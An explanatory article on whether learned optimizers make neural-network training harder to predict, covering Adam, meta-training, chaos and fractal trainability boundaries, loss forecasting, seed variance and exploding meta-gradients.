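# Does learning the learning rule itself make AI systems harder to predict?

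## Learned learning rules and four meanings of "predictable"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network does some task well, and a *learning rule* (or update rule) determines each change. People wrote nearly all the rules in common use. In a *learned optimizer*, the rule itself has parameters, usually in a second, much smaller network, and a separate round of training sets them. Research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and evaluate machine-learning experiments, now search for training methods too. Both developments raise the question of whether training becomes harder to predict when no person wrote the rule. "Predict" can mean at least four things, and the answer may differ between them.

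### From a formula to a network

Take a model with parameters θ and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does. The gradient g holds one slope for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way downhill:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α gₜ

Here t counts the steps, and α is the learning rate, a number that a person picks. Each gradient normally comes from a small random batch of the training data, so it is noisy.

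Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave this step a memory. Their rule keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Suppose a parameter's first gradient is 0.5. Gradient descent with α = 0.001 moves the parameter by 0.0005. In Adam, the corrected averages are 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio 0.5/√0.25 is 1, and the parameter moves by 0.001. If the gradient were 50, gradient descent would move the parameter by 0.05, but Adam would still move it by 0.001. As Kingma and Ba pointed out, α roughly caps the size of Adam's step whatever the scale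 of the gradients, and anyone can work that out from the formula before training starts.

A learned optimizer puts a network where the formula was:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − f_φ(features)

The features are quantities such as the gradient, its running averages and the parameter's current value; φ stands for the parameters of the small network f. Several later designs build on the one in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). It has 39 input features, including momentum (the running average of the gradient) over three timescales and eleven numbers that encode how many steps have passed. A network with two hidden layers of four units each turns these into a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter changes by 0.001 · d · e^(0.001 m). The rule has 197 adjustable numbers. It applies the same 197 to each parameter's features,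 so it can be used on a model of any size.

The difference between Adam and a learned rule is partly a matter of how much of the rule a person chose and how much came from a search. Somebody has to choose Adam's α and β, usually by running several trainings and keeping the values that worked best. Metz and colleagues note that this search is not formally different from training a learned optimizer. In practice, they differ in the number of settings, since random trial and error can handle a handful but becomes hopeless with hundreds.

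### Two loops

In *Celo2*, for example, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a learning rule on tiny image classifiers and then used it to train language models. The classifiers sorted 8-by-8-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, animals and vehicles.

One training run of one classifier is an *inner loop*. The classifier starts from random parameters, the rule changes them step by step, and the computer records the loss along the way. The *outer loop*, or meta-training, then changes φ so that later inner loops turn out better. Its objective is to find the φ that minimises

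average over tasks of (1/T) · [L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_T₋₁)]

where L is the classifier's loss and T is the *unroll length*, the number of inner steps that count towards the rule's score. Other objectives are possible. Averaging the loss over the run favours rules that bring it down early, while scoring only the final loss leaves a rule free to do badly for most of the run.

Moudgil and colleagues drew the run length T at random between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so half the runs are shorter than about 450 steps and fewer than a quarter go past 1,000. Every inner loop includes the early steps, but few reach the late ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) set out to correct this imbalance in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*.

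The outer loop also needs a direction in which to change φ. One way to find it is to compute the *meta-gradient*, the derivative of the run's result with respect to φ, by differentiating through every step of the run. Another is to use *evolution strategies*, which make random changes to φ and estimate the gradient by comparing the results. Moudgil and colleagues used a variant of evolution strategies and corrected φ after every 50 inner steps. The rule that then turns the gradient into a new φ is, in practice, often a human-written one, such as Adam, which Metz and colleagues used.

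After meta-training, φ stays fixed. The user applies the rule to, for example, a language model with 124 million parameters, picks a step size (which Moudgil and colleagues deliberately left to the user) and starts an ordinary training run. The data are now text, the model is a transformer, and the run lasts thousands of steps. Adam still updates the embeddings, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, so the learned rule does not train the whole model.

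This form of the idea goes back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). Their f was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and they trained it on simple quadratic functions, small image classifiers and the restyling of pictures. For the first two tasks, the inner runs lasted 100 steps and the outer loop worked on stretches of 20. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had already proposed learning the settings of simple update formulas in 1990, and Jürgen Schmidhuber studied networks that modify their own weights in the early 1990s.

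### Frozen rules, changing rules and two questions

The rule in the example is a *frozen rule*, meaning φ no longer changes while the rule trains new models. Its running averages still change, so it may produce different updates from the same gradient at step 10 and step 10,000, but the function from features to update stays the same.

Other rules keep changing while in use. In the simplest case, from *Gradient descent revisited via an adaptive online learning rate* (2018), a second gradient descent adjusts the learning rate α during the run. The derivative of the new loss with respect to α is minus the dot product of the new gradient and the old one, so α grows while successive gradients point the same way and shrinks when they point in opposite directions. The second gradient descent has its own learning rate, and Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Gradient Descent* to learn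 that rate the same way, then the one above it, and so on. Tests on a frozen rule remain valid for as long as people use it, but a rule that keeps changing may no longer be the one they tested.

Predicting what a learned rule will do is different from predicting which rule the outer loop will find. Two runs of the outer loop that start from different random numbers might produce quite different rules, each of which behaves steadily in use. Or every run might produce the same rule, and that rule might behave erratically on any model larger than the ones in meta-training. With Adam, only the few settings are left to find, because its formula was published in 2014. If a rule keeps changing during use, the two questions merge, because the search is still going on.

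### Four tests

*Sensitivity* is how much a run's result changes when its start or settings change very slightly. To measure it, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, train a network for some number of steps, copy it, and add a small disturbance to the copy's parameters. They then train both networks on the same batches in the same order, so any difference at the end must come from the disturbance. Their measures include the distance between the two sets of parameters and the loss barrier, which is the largest extra loss on the straight line between the two finished networks. A substantial barrier means that the runs settled in different valleys of the loss, even if both networks perform equally well. If such differences grow exponentially while the run stays within bounds, the run is chaotic, and nobody can forecast its exact course for long. The same test works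 one level up, by disturbing φ slightly and measuring how much the inner loops change.

*Seed spread* is the variation between runs that differ only in their random numbers, which typically set the starting parameters and the order of the data. It is measured by repeating a run with only the seed changed, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. Without this measurement, an apparent difference between two training methods may be noise. The repeats can take a lot of compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing set of language models to reach ten seeds at each of five sizes. A learned rule has two seed spreads, one from repeating the inner loop with φ fixed and another, easy to overlook, from repeating the outer loop. In one comparison, Metz and colleagues ran the outer loop with three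 seeds at each of five learning rates and showed the best rule, which is a poor guide to what the outer loop usually finds.

*Extrapolation* means forecasting large, long or unfamiliar runs from small, short or familiar ones. For size, the usual tool is a scaling law, a curve such as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computation, L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, and small runs supply estimates of L∞, A and a. The test is whether the curve fits runs that played no part in drawing it. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, the fit used only runs below a fixed compute limit, and the check used five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further out the forecast goes. With the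 other terms held fixed, an error of 0.01 in a shifts the forecast excess over the floor by about 5 percent at 100 times the compute and by almost 10 percent at 10,000 times.

Long training runs pose a problem specific to learned rules. One of the time features in the design of Metz and colleagues is tanh(t/100,000). It never exceeds 0.02 in their 2,000-step meta-training runs but reaches about 0.46 at step 50,000, and meta-training did not constrain the network's behaviour on such an input. Successful extrapolation also differs from good performance on a new task. Extrapolation succeeds if a rule breaks down where people expected it to, and fails if the rule works unexpectedly well.

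*Legibility* is whether a person who reads the rule can say what it will do. The test is to ask a reader for a prediction, such as what happens to the step if every gradient doubles, and then check it. A reader can predict this correctly for Adam. Metz and colleagues remark that very small learned rules "blur the line" with hand-written ones, since both come down to a few arithmetic operations on each parameter. The 197 numbers of one such rule would fit on a page, but that does not make them readable. Legibility can also be partial. The rule of Moudgil and colleagues rescales the network's output to a standard size before multiplying it by the user's step size. A reader can therefore tell how far each block of parameters will move, apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights, but not in which direction.

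A system can be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. Two runs can reach entirely different parameters and still end with the same loss, which gives high sensitivity and low seed spread. Seed spread also depends on the choice of score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates a model's accuracy on a finite set of examples from its accuracy on the whole population they come from, and the first can vary far more between runs. Low seed spread does not guarantee extrapolation, since ten seeds may agree closely at 2,000 steps and all fail at 20,000. A person who perfectly understands the one-line rule for gradient descent may still be unable to say where 10,000 repetitions of it will lead, and a rule that nobody can read may produce losses that follow a smooth curve.

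### What to compare a learned rule with

None of these measurements means much without a baseline. If models trained by a learned rule vary by two percentage points between seeds, that figure has to be compared with the variation under Adam, which depends on Adam's settings. Too high a learning rate can make any rule unstable, so a poorly tuned Adam would make almost any competitor look stable.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) compares a learned optimizer with Adam, both at Adam's default settings and with settings chosen for the task. On a small image model, the learned optimizer reached 31.2 percent accuracy, compared with 25.4 percent for default Adam and 32.4 percent for tuned Adam, so whether it beat Adam depended on Adam's settings. Adam's standard deviation across seeds was also lower after tuning,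 at 1.3 points compared with 3.1, although three seeds are too few to put much weight on the difference.

The hand-written rule therefore needs as much tuning as the learned one, and it is not obvious how to count that tuning. Choi and colleagues meta-trained once for all their tasks, which took 0.87 GPU-hours. The search for good settings of AdamW, a close relative of Adam, took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours on the image model alone. But meta-training is only part of what goes into a learned rule. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained theirs only on pictures, but they also tuned it with a 30-million-parameter language model, whose loss they used to compare network widths and averaging times.

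## How predictable training is under hand-written rules

Even with hand-written learning rules, training is predictable in some cases and not in others. Gradient descent can be chaotic on a loss function with a single parameter, but researchers have forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter language model to within 0.2 percent.

### Gradient descent on a single number

Take the loss (x² − 1)²/4. It has two minima, at x = 1 and x = −1, and a hump of height 1/4 between them. The gradient is x³ − x, so gradient descent with step size 2 gives

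x ← x − 2(x³ − x) = 3x − 2x³

From x = 0.5, the next four values are 1.25, −0.156, −0.461 and −1.187. The run jumps between the two valleys and does not settle. As Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, points out, a change of variable solves this case exactly. Write x = √2 · sin θ. Since sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ,

3x − 2x³ = √2 · (3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ) = √2 · sin 3θ

Each step triples the angle. If two runs start with angles 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the gap is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ after one step, 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after two, and about 1 after 21. By then one run can't be used to predict the other. Measuring the starting angle to one more decimal place extends the forecast by only about two steps.

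The *Lyapunov exponent* λ expresses this growth as a rate. Let f be the update, here f(x) = 3x − 2x³. Its derivative f′(x) is the factor by which one step stretches a very small error, and λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of that factor:

λ = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(x_T₋₁)|]

A small error grows roughly like e^(λt) if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. Here λ = ln 3, or about 1.10. A positive λ in a run that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos. With an initial error of ε, the forecast becomes unreliable after about ln(1/ε)/λ steps.

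The average loss is still easy to forecast. Because x² − 1 = −cos 2θ, the loss at any step is cos²(2θ)/4. From almost every start, repeated tripling spreads the angle evenly around the circle, where cos² averages 1/2, so the long-run average loss is exactly 1/8. The losses at different steps are also uncorrelated, and over 10,000 steps their average typically lies within about 0.001 of 1/8. By contrast, predicting which valley the run will be in at step 50 requires knowing the start to more than twenty decimal places. Although the average loss is predictable, it is half the height of the hump, and this run never finds a minimum.

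How much of this happens depends on the step size. In Hofmann's analysis of the same loss, steps up to 0.83 lower the loss every time, from any start that converges. Between 0.83 and 1, the run still reaches a minimum, though the loss may rise on the way. Just above 1, it settles into alternating between two points on either side of a minimum. At 1.236 the two points become four, and as the step size grows further the number keeps doubling, at shorter and shorter intervals that close in on a limit of about 1.302. Past that limit, the run is chaotic at some step sizes and periodic at others, and above 2 it generally diverges. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) had already found the same doubling on other losses, and *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) reduced several regression models to a cubic map of this kind.

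### Tiny changes to the weights of real networks

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured a Lyapunov exponent in a network with one hidden layer of 64 units that classified handwritten digits. They computed each gradient from all 60,000 training images, which removed the noise of random batches. For each of 50 starting points, they made copies whose parameters each differed from the original by at most 10⁻⁸, and tracked how far the copies drifted from it. At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The exponent averaged 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step while it was growing.

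A learning rate of 10 is far higher than people normally use, and the exponential growth didn't begin until somewhere between 1 and 10. But the network still learned at rates that produced this growth. It reached 90 percent test accuracy in the fewest steps at a rate of about 7.5, which is also about where nearly every starting point began to show exponential growth. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), describes smooth convergence at small rates, irregular convergence at intermediate ones, and failure to learn at large ones. So, unlike the cubic map, a network can be chaotic for a few dozen steps of training and still learn something useful.

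Kwok and colleagues used more ordinary settings in their disturbance experiment. They mainly tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The learning rate rose during the first 2 percent of training and then declined. They disturbed the weights either along the gradient of one extra batch or with random noise, and scaled both to the size of the network's initial weights. At the very start of training, a batch disturbance of 0.01 percent reliably produced a large loss barrier between the two finished networks. Even changing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same disturbances did much less 0.5 percent of the way through training, while the learning rate was still rising. By the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10 percent produced any barrier.

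A barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same function, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the network's parameters but not its function. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering of the neurons that would line the two networks up, but the barriers remained. They also measured how similar the signals inside the networks were, and found larger differences after earlier and larger disturbances. The networks had apparently found different ways of doing the task, even though they did it about equally well.

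It is doubtful that this is chaos in the strict sense, because neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, as Kwok and colleagues note. The exponential growth in the digit classifier occurred at much higher learning rates and without random batches. Ordinary training can therefore safely be called sensitive, but there is good evidence of chaos only at some large learning rates.

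Sensitivity also differs between hand-written rules. In the ResNet experiments, training was more sensitive with Adam, or with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, than with plain gradient descent on random batches. Raising the learning rate more slowly, using larger batches and making the network wider and shallower each reduced the barriers, but combining the slower rise with the wider network did not remove them at the start of training. A learned rule could therefore seem unusually sensitive compared with gradient descent but normal compared with Adam.

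Networks already trained on one task are generally much steadier when they learn another. There are exceptions. For the language model BERT, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two tasks.

### The border between converging and diverging settings

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, varied the training settings between runs but kept the starting weights the same. The network was tiny, with 272 parameters and 272 random training examples. Its two layers had separate learning rates, which were the axes of an image 4,096 pixels wide and high. Each pixel represented a full training run, usually of 500 steps, and was blue if the run converged and red if it diverged. Sohl-Dickstein then zoomed in on the border between blue and red in about 50 images, each at twice the magnification of the one before.

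An ordinary curve looks straight after a few such zooms, but this border stayed intricate through a magnification of over ten billion. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, which included a linear network, training on random batches and training on a single example. Sohl-Dickstein had expected the noise of random batches to blur the fine structure, but it did not.

The usual measure of such a border is its fractal dimension D, which is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a curve so convoluted that it nearly fills the plane. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. If someone knows the learning rates only to within ε, the share of settings near the border whose outcome they can't predict shrinks roughly like ε^(2−D) as ε gets smaller. Knowing the rates ten times more precisely therefore reduces that share by 90 percent if the border is smooth, but by less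 than 5 percent if D = 1.98.

Training is often fastest close to the border where it starts to diverge. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss has a curvature of 100 in its steep direction and 1 in its shallow direction. Each step with learning rate α multiplies the error in the steep direction by 1 − 100α and in the shallow direction by 1 − α. Training diverges once α exceeds 0.02, but a small α makes progress in the shallow direction very slow. The best constant value is 2/101, or about 0.0198, which is 99 percent of the way to divergence. Real losses are not bowl-shaped, but Sohl-Dickstein also observes that the best settings typically lie near the edge of instability. An outer loop that optimizes for fast training will move settings toward the same region, where meta-gradients are hardest to use.

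Training is still predictable for some settings, despite the fractal structure at the border. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom, and says that some parts of the border cannot be fractal. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is almost zero, only the last layer learns, so the problem becomes linear regression, whose behaviour has an exact formula.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the exercise with a transformer of 95,973 parameters that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Torkamandi trained it with Adam, using one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. The region of stable convergence had an intricate border, with an estimated dimension that ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 depending on where it was measured. A run counted as converged only if, among other conditions, its late losses averaged below 0.4.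 A slight fluctuation can move a run near that cut-off to either side, so some of the fine structure behind these estimates may come from the criterion.

The images are experimental, but Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, have proofs for a simpler problem. The task is to find two vectors u and v whose product u·v equals a target y, with loss (u·v − y)²/2. If both are the same single number x and y = 1, the update is the cubic map again. For almost every start, gradient descent reaches a solution if its step size is below the following value, and fails to if it is above:

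η* = the smaller of 1/|y| and 8 / (s + √(s² − 16y(u·v − y)))

where s is the sum of the squared lengths of u and v. From u = 2 and v = 0 with a target of 1, the critical step size is 0.828.

In this problem, it is easy to calculate whether a run will converge but hard to predict which solution it will reach. Close to the critical step size, arbitrarily small changes in the starting point can lead to solutions of any size, all with zero loss. The number of distinguishable paths grows at least as fast as 3 to the power of the number of steps, which is the rate for angle tripling. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the convergence border fractal, with a dimension of about 1.249 in the example studied.

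In the penalised problem, reducing the step size makes training more predictable, at least for small penalties. Liang and Montúfar give a step size below which almost every start leads to a solution, and below half that size almost every run goes to the nearest solution. They saw a similar division in a three-layer network trained on photographs. At smaller step sizes, the final curvature of the loss stayed close to a smooth curve as the step size changed, but at larger ones, slight changes in step size scattered it over almost the whole possible range.

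### Loss curves and seeds

The strongest evidence of regularity comes from families of models in which size, data and learning rate grow together. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters with Adam, each for the length of run that makes best use of its computation. They subtracted the estimated floor L₀ from each loss curve and divided by what was left at the end:

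ℓ(x) = [L(x) − L₀] / [L(1) − L₀]

where x is the fraction of the run completed. The rescaled curves of all sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. When the learning rate declined to zero, they differed by less than the ordinary variation between seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

Different models can agree better than repeats of the same model because each curve is divided by its own final value. A run that is slightly unlucky near the end also finishes with a slightly high loss, so the division cancels much of the bad luck. The division also means that the collapse is not yet a forecast, because the final value is known only after training. The collapse is a sensitive check on whether a family of models is scaling properly. Keeping one learning rate for all widths spoiled the collapse even at sizes where the final losses were virtually identical. *Abra*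 (2026) found the same collapse in models that generate images, within the first 15 percent of training.

Researchers have also made genuine forecasts. *Predict before you train* predicted the losses of its five larger particle-physics models with an average error of 0.26 percent and a worst error of 0.66 percent. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of a family of open language models, reports a forecast that the team registered in advance. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss of the family's largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, and used 300 times less computation than the training run. The team trained that model with a hand-written variant of Adam that keeps each weight matrix at its initial overall size.

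These percentages make the predictions look slightly more accurate than they are, because they are fractions of the whole loss, including the floor. If the loss is 2.5 and the floor is 2, an error of 0.2 percent is 1 percent of the part that training can change. The particle-physics study also tried several learning rates and seeds at each size and kept only the best run, so its curve describes well-tuned runs.

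Less careful forecasts are less accurate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Benchmark scores are also hard to predict. In the Delphi family, accuracy on hard benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the probability of the right answers improves smoothly. A recipe that works at one model size can also cause problems at the next. Marin reused the data and training schedule of an 8-billion-parameter model for one with 32 billion. Most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps and the team had to intervene.

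Loss varies little between random seeds in pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters and measured a standard deviation of 0.0082 in their loss when both the starting weights and the order of the data changed. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the order gave 0.0072. If the two sources added up as independent noise, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Each estimate rests on only five models, so the gap between 0.0105 and the measured 0.0082 is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a sensitive system in which any disturbance produces nearly the full spread.

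How much test scores vary between random seeds depends on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds each to see whether a first phase of training on artificial data helps. In every category of practical task, the effect of that phase had the same sign for all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of models trained without that phase differed by 1.6 points between seeds.

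Fine-tuning results can vary even more between runs. Across five seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4 points on two standard language tasks, but significant variation on many others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error (±3.4 points) of a 1,000-question benchmark. An occasional run can still go badly when the standard deviation is small, and *PolyPythias* reports outliers among its fifty runs.

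### Ordinary training on the four tests

Hand-written rules fail the sensitivity test early in training but do much better later, so it would be unfair to mark a learned rule down just because two almost identical runs end with different weights. A fair comparison would measure how large a disturbance each rule tolerates at the same point in training on the same network.

In ordinary training, pre-training loss varies little between random seeds, but results for fine-tuned models and narrow benchmarks are much less consistent. Loss can also be forecast by extrapolation, provided that the settings are scaled carefully and the run stays away from the point where training becomes unstable. These are substantial conditions, and people learned to meet them through years of work with a few fixed formulas. They don't have that experience with a new learned rule.

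Hand-written rules make a single training step easy to understand, but not a whole run. As Hofmann recounts, Cohen and colleagues observed that gradient descent on the full data drives the largest curvature of a network's loss up to about 2 divided by the learning rate, then keeps improving while it oscillates. They found this by experiment in 2021, although Augustin-Louis Cauchy had published the formula for gradient descent in 1847.

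## Why gradients through a whole training run explode

To improve a learning rule by gradient descent, an outer loop must compute how the result of a training run would change if φ changed slightly. The chain rule gives this gradient exactly for a run of any length, but for long runs the gradient is often too large or too small for the outer loop to use.

### The product of Jacobians

Let s be everything that changes during a run, meaning the model's parameters and any running averages that the rule keeps. If f now stands for one whole training step, the run is

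sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, φ)

A change in φ alters the step itself, and it has already altered the state from which the step starts. The chain rule adds the two effects:

dsₜ₊₁/dφ = Jₜ · dsₜ/dφ + bₜ

Here bₜ is the derivative of the step with respect to φ for a fixed state, and Jₜ is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. If the starting state does not depend on φ, then after T steps

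ds_T/dφ = b_T₋₁ + J_T₋₁ b_T₋₂ + J_T₋₁ J_T₋₂ b_T₋₃ + … + (J_T₋₁ J_T₋₂ ⋯ J₁) b₀

Multiplying this sum by the gradient of the final loss gives the meta-gradient. If the rule's score is the average loss over the run, the meta-gradient is the average of such products, one for each step.

Each term follows the effect of φ on one step through all the steps after it. In a run of 1,000 steps, the effect on the first step passes through 999 Jacobians. If each Jacobian stretches the effect by 1 percent, it grows by a factor of about 21,000, or about 10⁴³ in a run of 10,000 steps. The effect nearly vanishes if each Jacobian shrinks it by 1 percent instead. The long-run rate of stretching is called the run's Lyapunov exponent.

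For gradient descent with step size η, the Jacobian of each step is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, used this Jacobian to derive how a run's final loss depends on its learning rate. A direction with curvature λ contributes a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, and the size of this factor also determines whether gradient descent converges in that direction. For a one-step run, the formula contains no Jacobians and reduces to the derivative used by self-adjusting learning rates. That derivative avoids the long product of Jacobians but ignores the learning rate's effects beyond that step.

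A learned optimizer uses a network in place of η. If the network's update for a parameter changes by c for each unit of change in that parameter's gradient, then c replaces η in the Jacobian, which also has terms for the network's other inputs. People can choose a small η, but nobody sets c directly, because it depends on φ and on all the features at that step.

People often judge a Jacobian by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches the directions it does not turn. If they are all smaller than 1 in size, applying the same Jacobian repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, but a sequence of different Jacobians can still make vectors grow. For example, suppose one matrix sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2x). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating between them can make a vector four times as large every two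 steps. This cannot happen with plain gradient descent, because its Jacobians are symmetric, but it can happen with momentum and learned rules.

Backpropagation works through the product from the last step to the first, so it needs every intermediate state. For a model whose parameters take up a gigabyte, a run of tens of thousands of steps would fill tens of terabytes. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided this by running training backwards and recomputing each state. If momentum multiplies its running average by 0.9 at each step, the reverse run has to divide by 0.9. Over 100 steps, this makes a rounding error grow about 38,000-fold. They therefore stored the digits lost in each multiplication, which took 200 times less memory than storing the whole run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*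 (2025) still lists storage as the primary challenge.

### Learning a single step size

The simplest learned rule has one parameter, the step size η. Take the loss x²/2 and start at x = 1. The gradient is x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − η. After 100 steps, x is (1 − η)¹⁰⁰ and the loss is

F(η) = (1 − η)²⁰⁰ / 2

The Jacobian is 1 − η at every step, and the direct effect of η on step k, counting from zero, is −(1 − η)ᵏ. All 100 terms of the sum are therefore equal to −(1 − η)⁹⁹. Multiplying their total by the final gradient, (1 − η)¹⁰⁰, gives

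F′(η) = −100 (1 − η)¹⁹⁹

| Step size η | Final loss | Derivative of the final loss | Derivative of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | −10⁻⁵⁸ | −400 |
| 1.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 222 |
| 2.1 | 9 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 182 |

The best step size is 1, which reaches the minimum in a single step. The derivative has the right sign in every row, since η should rise from 0.5 and fall from 1.9 or 2.1, but its size is no guide to how far η should move. An outer loop with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise η from 0.5 by 10⁻⁶⁰ and lower it from 2.1 by 170 million. The derivative is about 10¹⁷ times larger at 2.1 than at 1.9, so no fixed outer learning rate works for both.

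Yet this run is predictable, because the formula gives the loss at every step for every η. At η = 2.1, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the starting point grows to about 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps, but x grows by the same factor, so the forecast stays accurate to ten digits. The derivative is huge only because the loss is huge, and the derivative of the log loss is an ordinary size.

In a chaotic run, the derivative is huge because the loss rises and falls rapidly as the starting point changes. In the angle-tripling example, the loss after T steps from a starting angle θ is cos²(2 · 3ᵀθ)/4. It never exceeds 1/4, but its slope with respect to θ can reach 3ᵀ/2, or about 1.7 billion after 20 steps. By then the loss rises and falls once every 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, so the slope does not indicate whether a step of any useful size will lower the loss. Taking the logarithm of the loss does not help, because the logarithm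 rises and falls just as often. An exploding meta-gradient is therefore not by itself evidence that training is unpredictable, since it can come from a chaotic run or from one that is easy to forecast.

The derivative can grow for a while even in a run that converges smoothly. With η = 0.01, x shrinks by 1 percent per step, and its derivative with respect to η after k steps is −k · 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. This starts at zero, reaches about −37 at step 100 and then returns towards zero. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand, 2022) named this temporary growth and analysed it for quadratic losses. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) extended the analysis to any smooth procedure in which each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1. Its bound on the derivative's error contains a similar term, kρᵏ⁻¹. Growth over the first hundred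 steps may therefore mean only that the run is converging slowly.

### The theorem for bowl-shaped losses

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, proved that the single-number example is typical of bowl-shaped losses. Their loss is ½wᵀHw, where H has largest curvature L and smallest curvature α, both positive. Gradient descent starts at distance 1 from the minimum and takes t steps. As a function of the step size, the final loss F(η) is strictly convex, so it has a single best value and no false ones where the outer loop could get stuck. Its derivative is still badly behaved. For step sizes between 0 and 2/L,

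|F′(η)| ≤ t L² · max(|1 − ηα|²ᵗ⁻¹, |1 − ηL|²ᵗ⁻¹)

and for step sizes above 2/L,

|F′(η)| ≥ c₁² L² t (ηL − 1)²ᵗ⁻¹ − L² t

where c₁ is the component of the starting point along the steepest direction. Below 2/L, both |1 − ηα| and |1 − ηL| are smaller than 1, so the meta-gradient vanishes exponentially as the run gets longer. Above 2/L, ηL − 1 is larger than 1 and the meta-gradient explodes. The border is the familiar one between converging and diverging.

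Wang and colleagues also proved that the logarithm cures the problem. The derivative of (1/t) · log F(η) never exceeds

4L³ / (c² α (L − α))

however long the run is. Here c is the smaller of the starting point's components along the steepest and shallowest directions. Gradient descent on this objective, with outer steps that shrink like 1/√k, converges to the best step size. The bound becomes infinite when L = α, and the single-number example shows why: a step size of 1 brings the loss to exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When the curvatures differ, no constant step size can do that.

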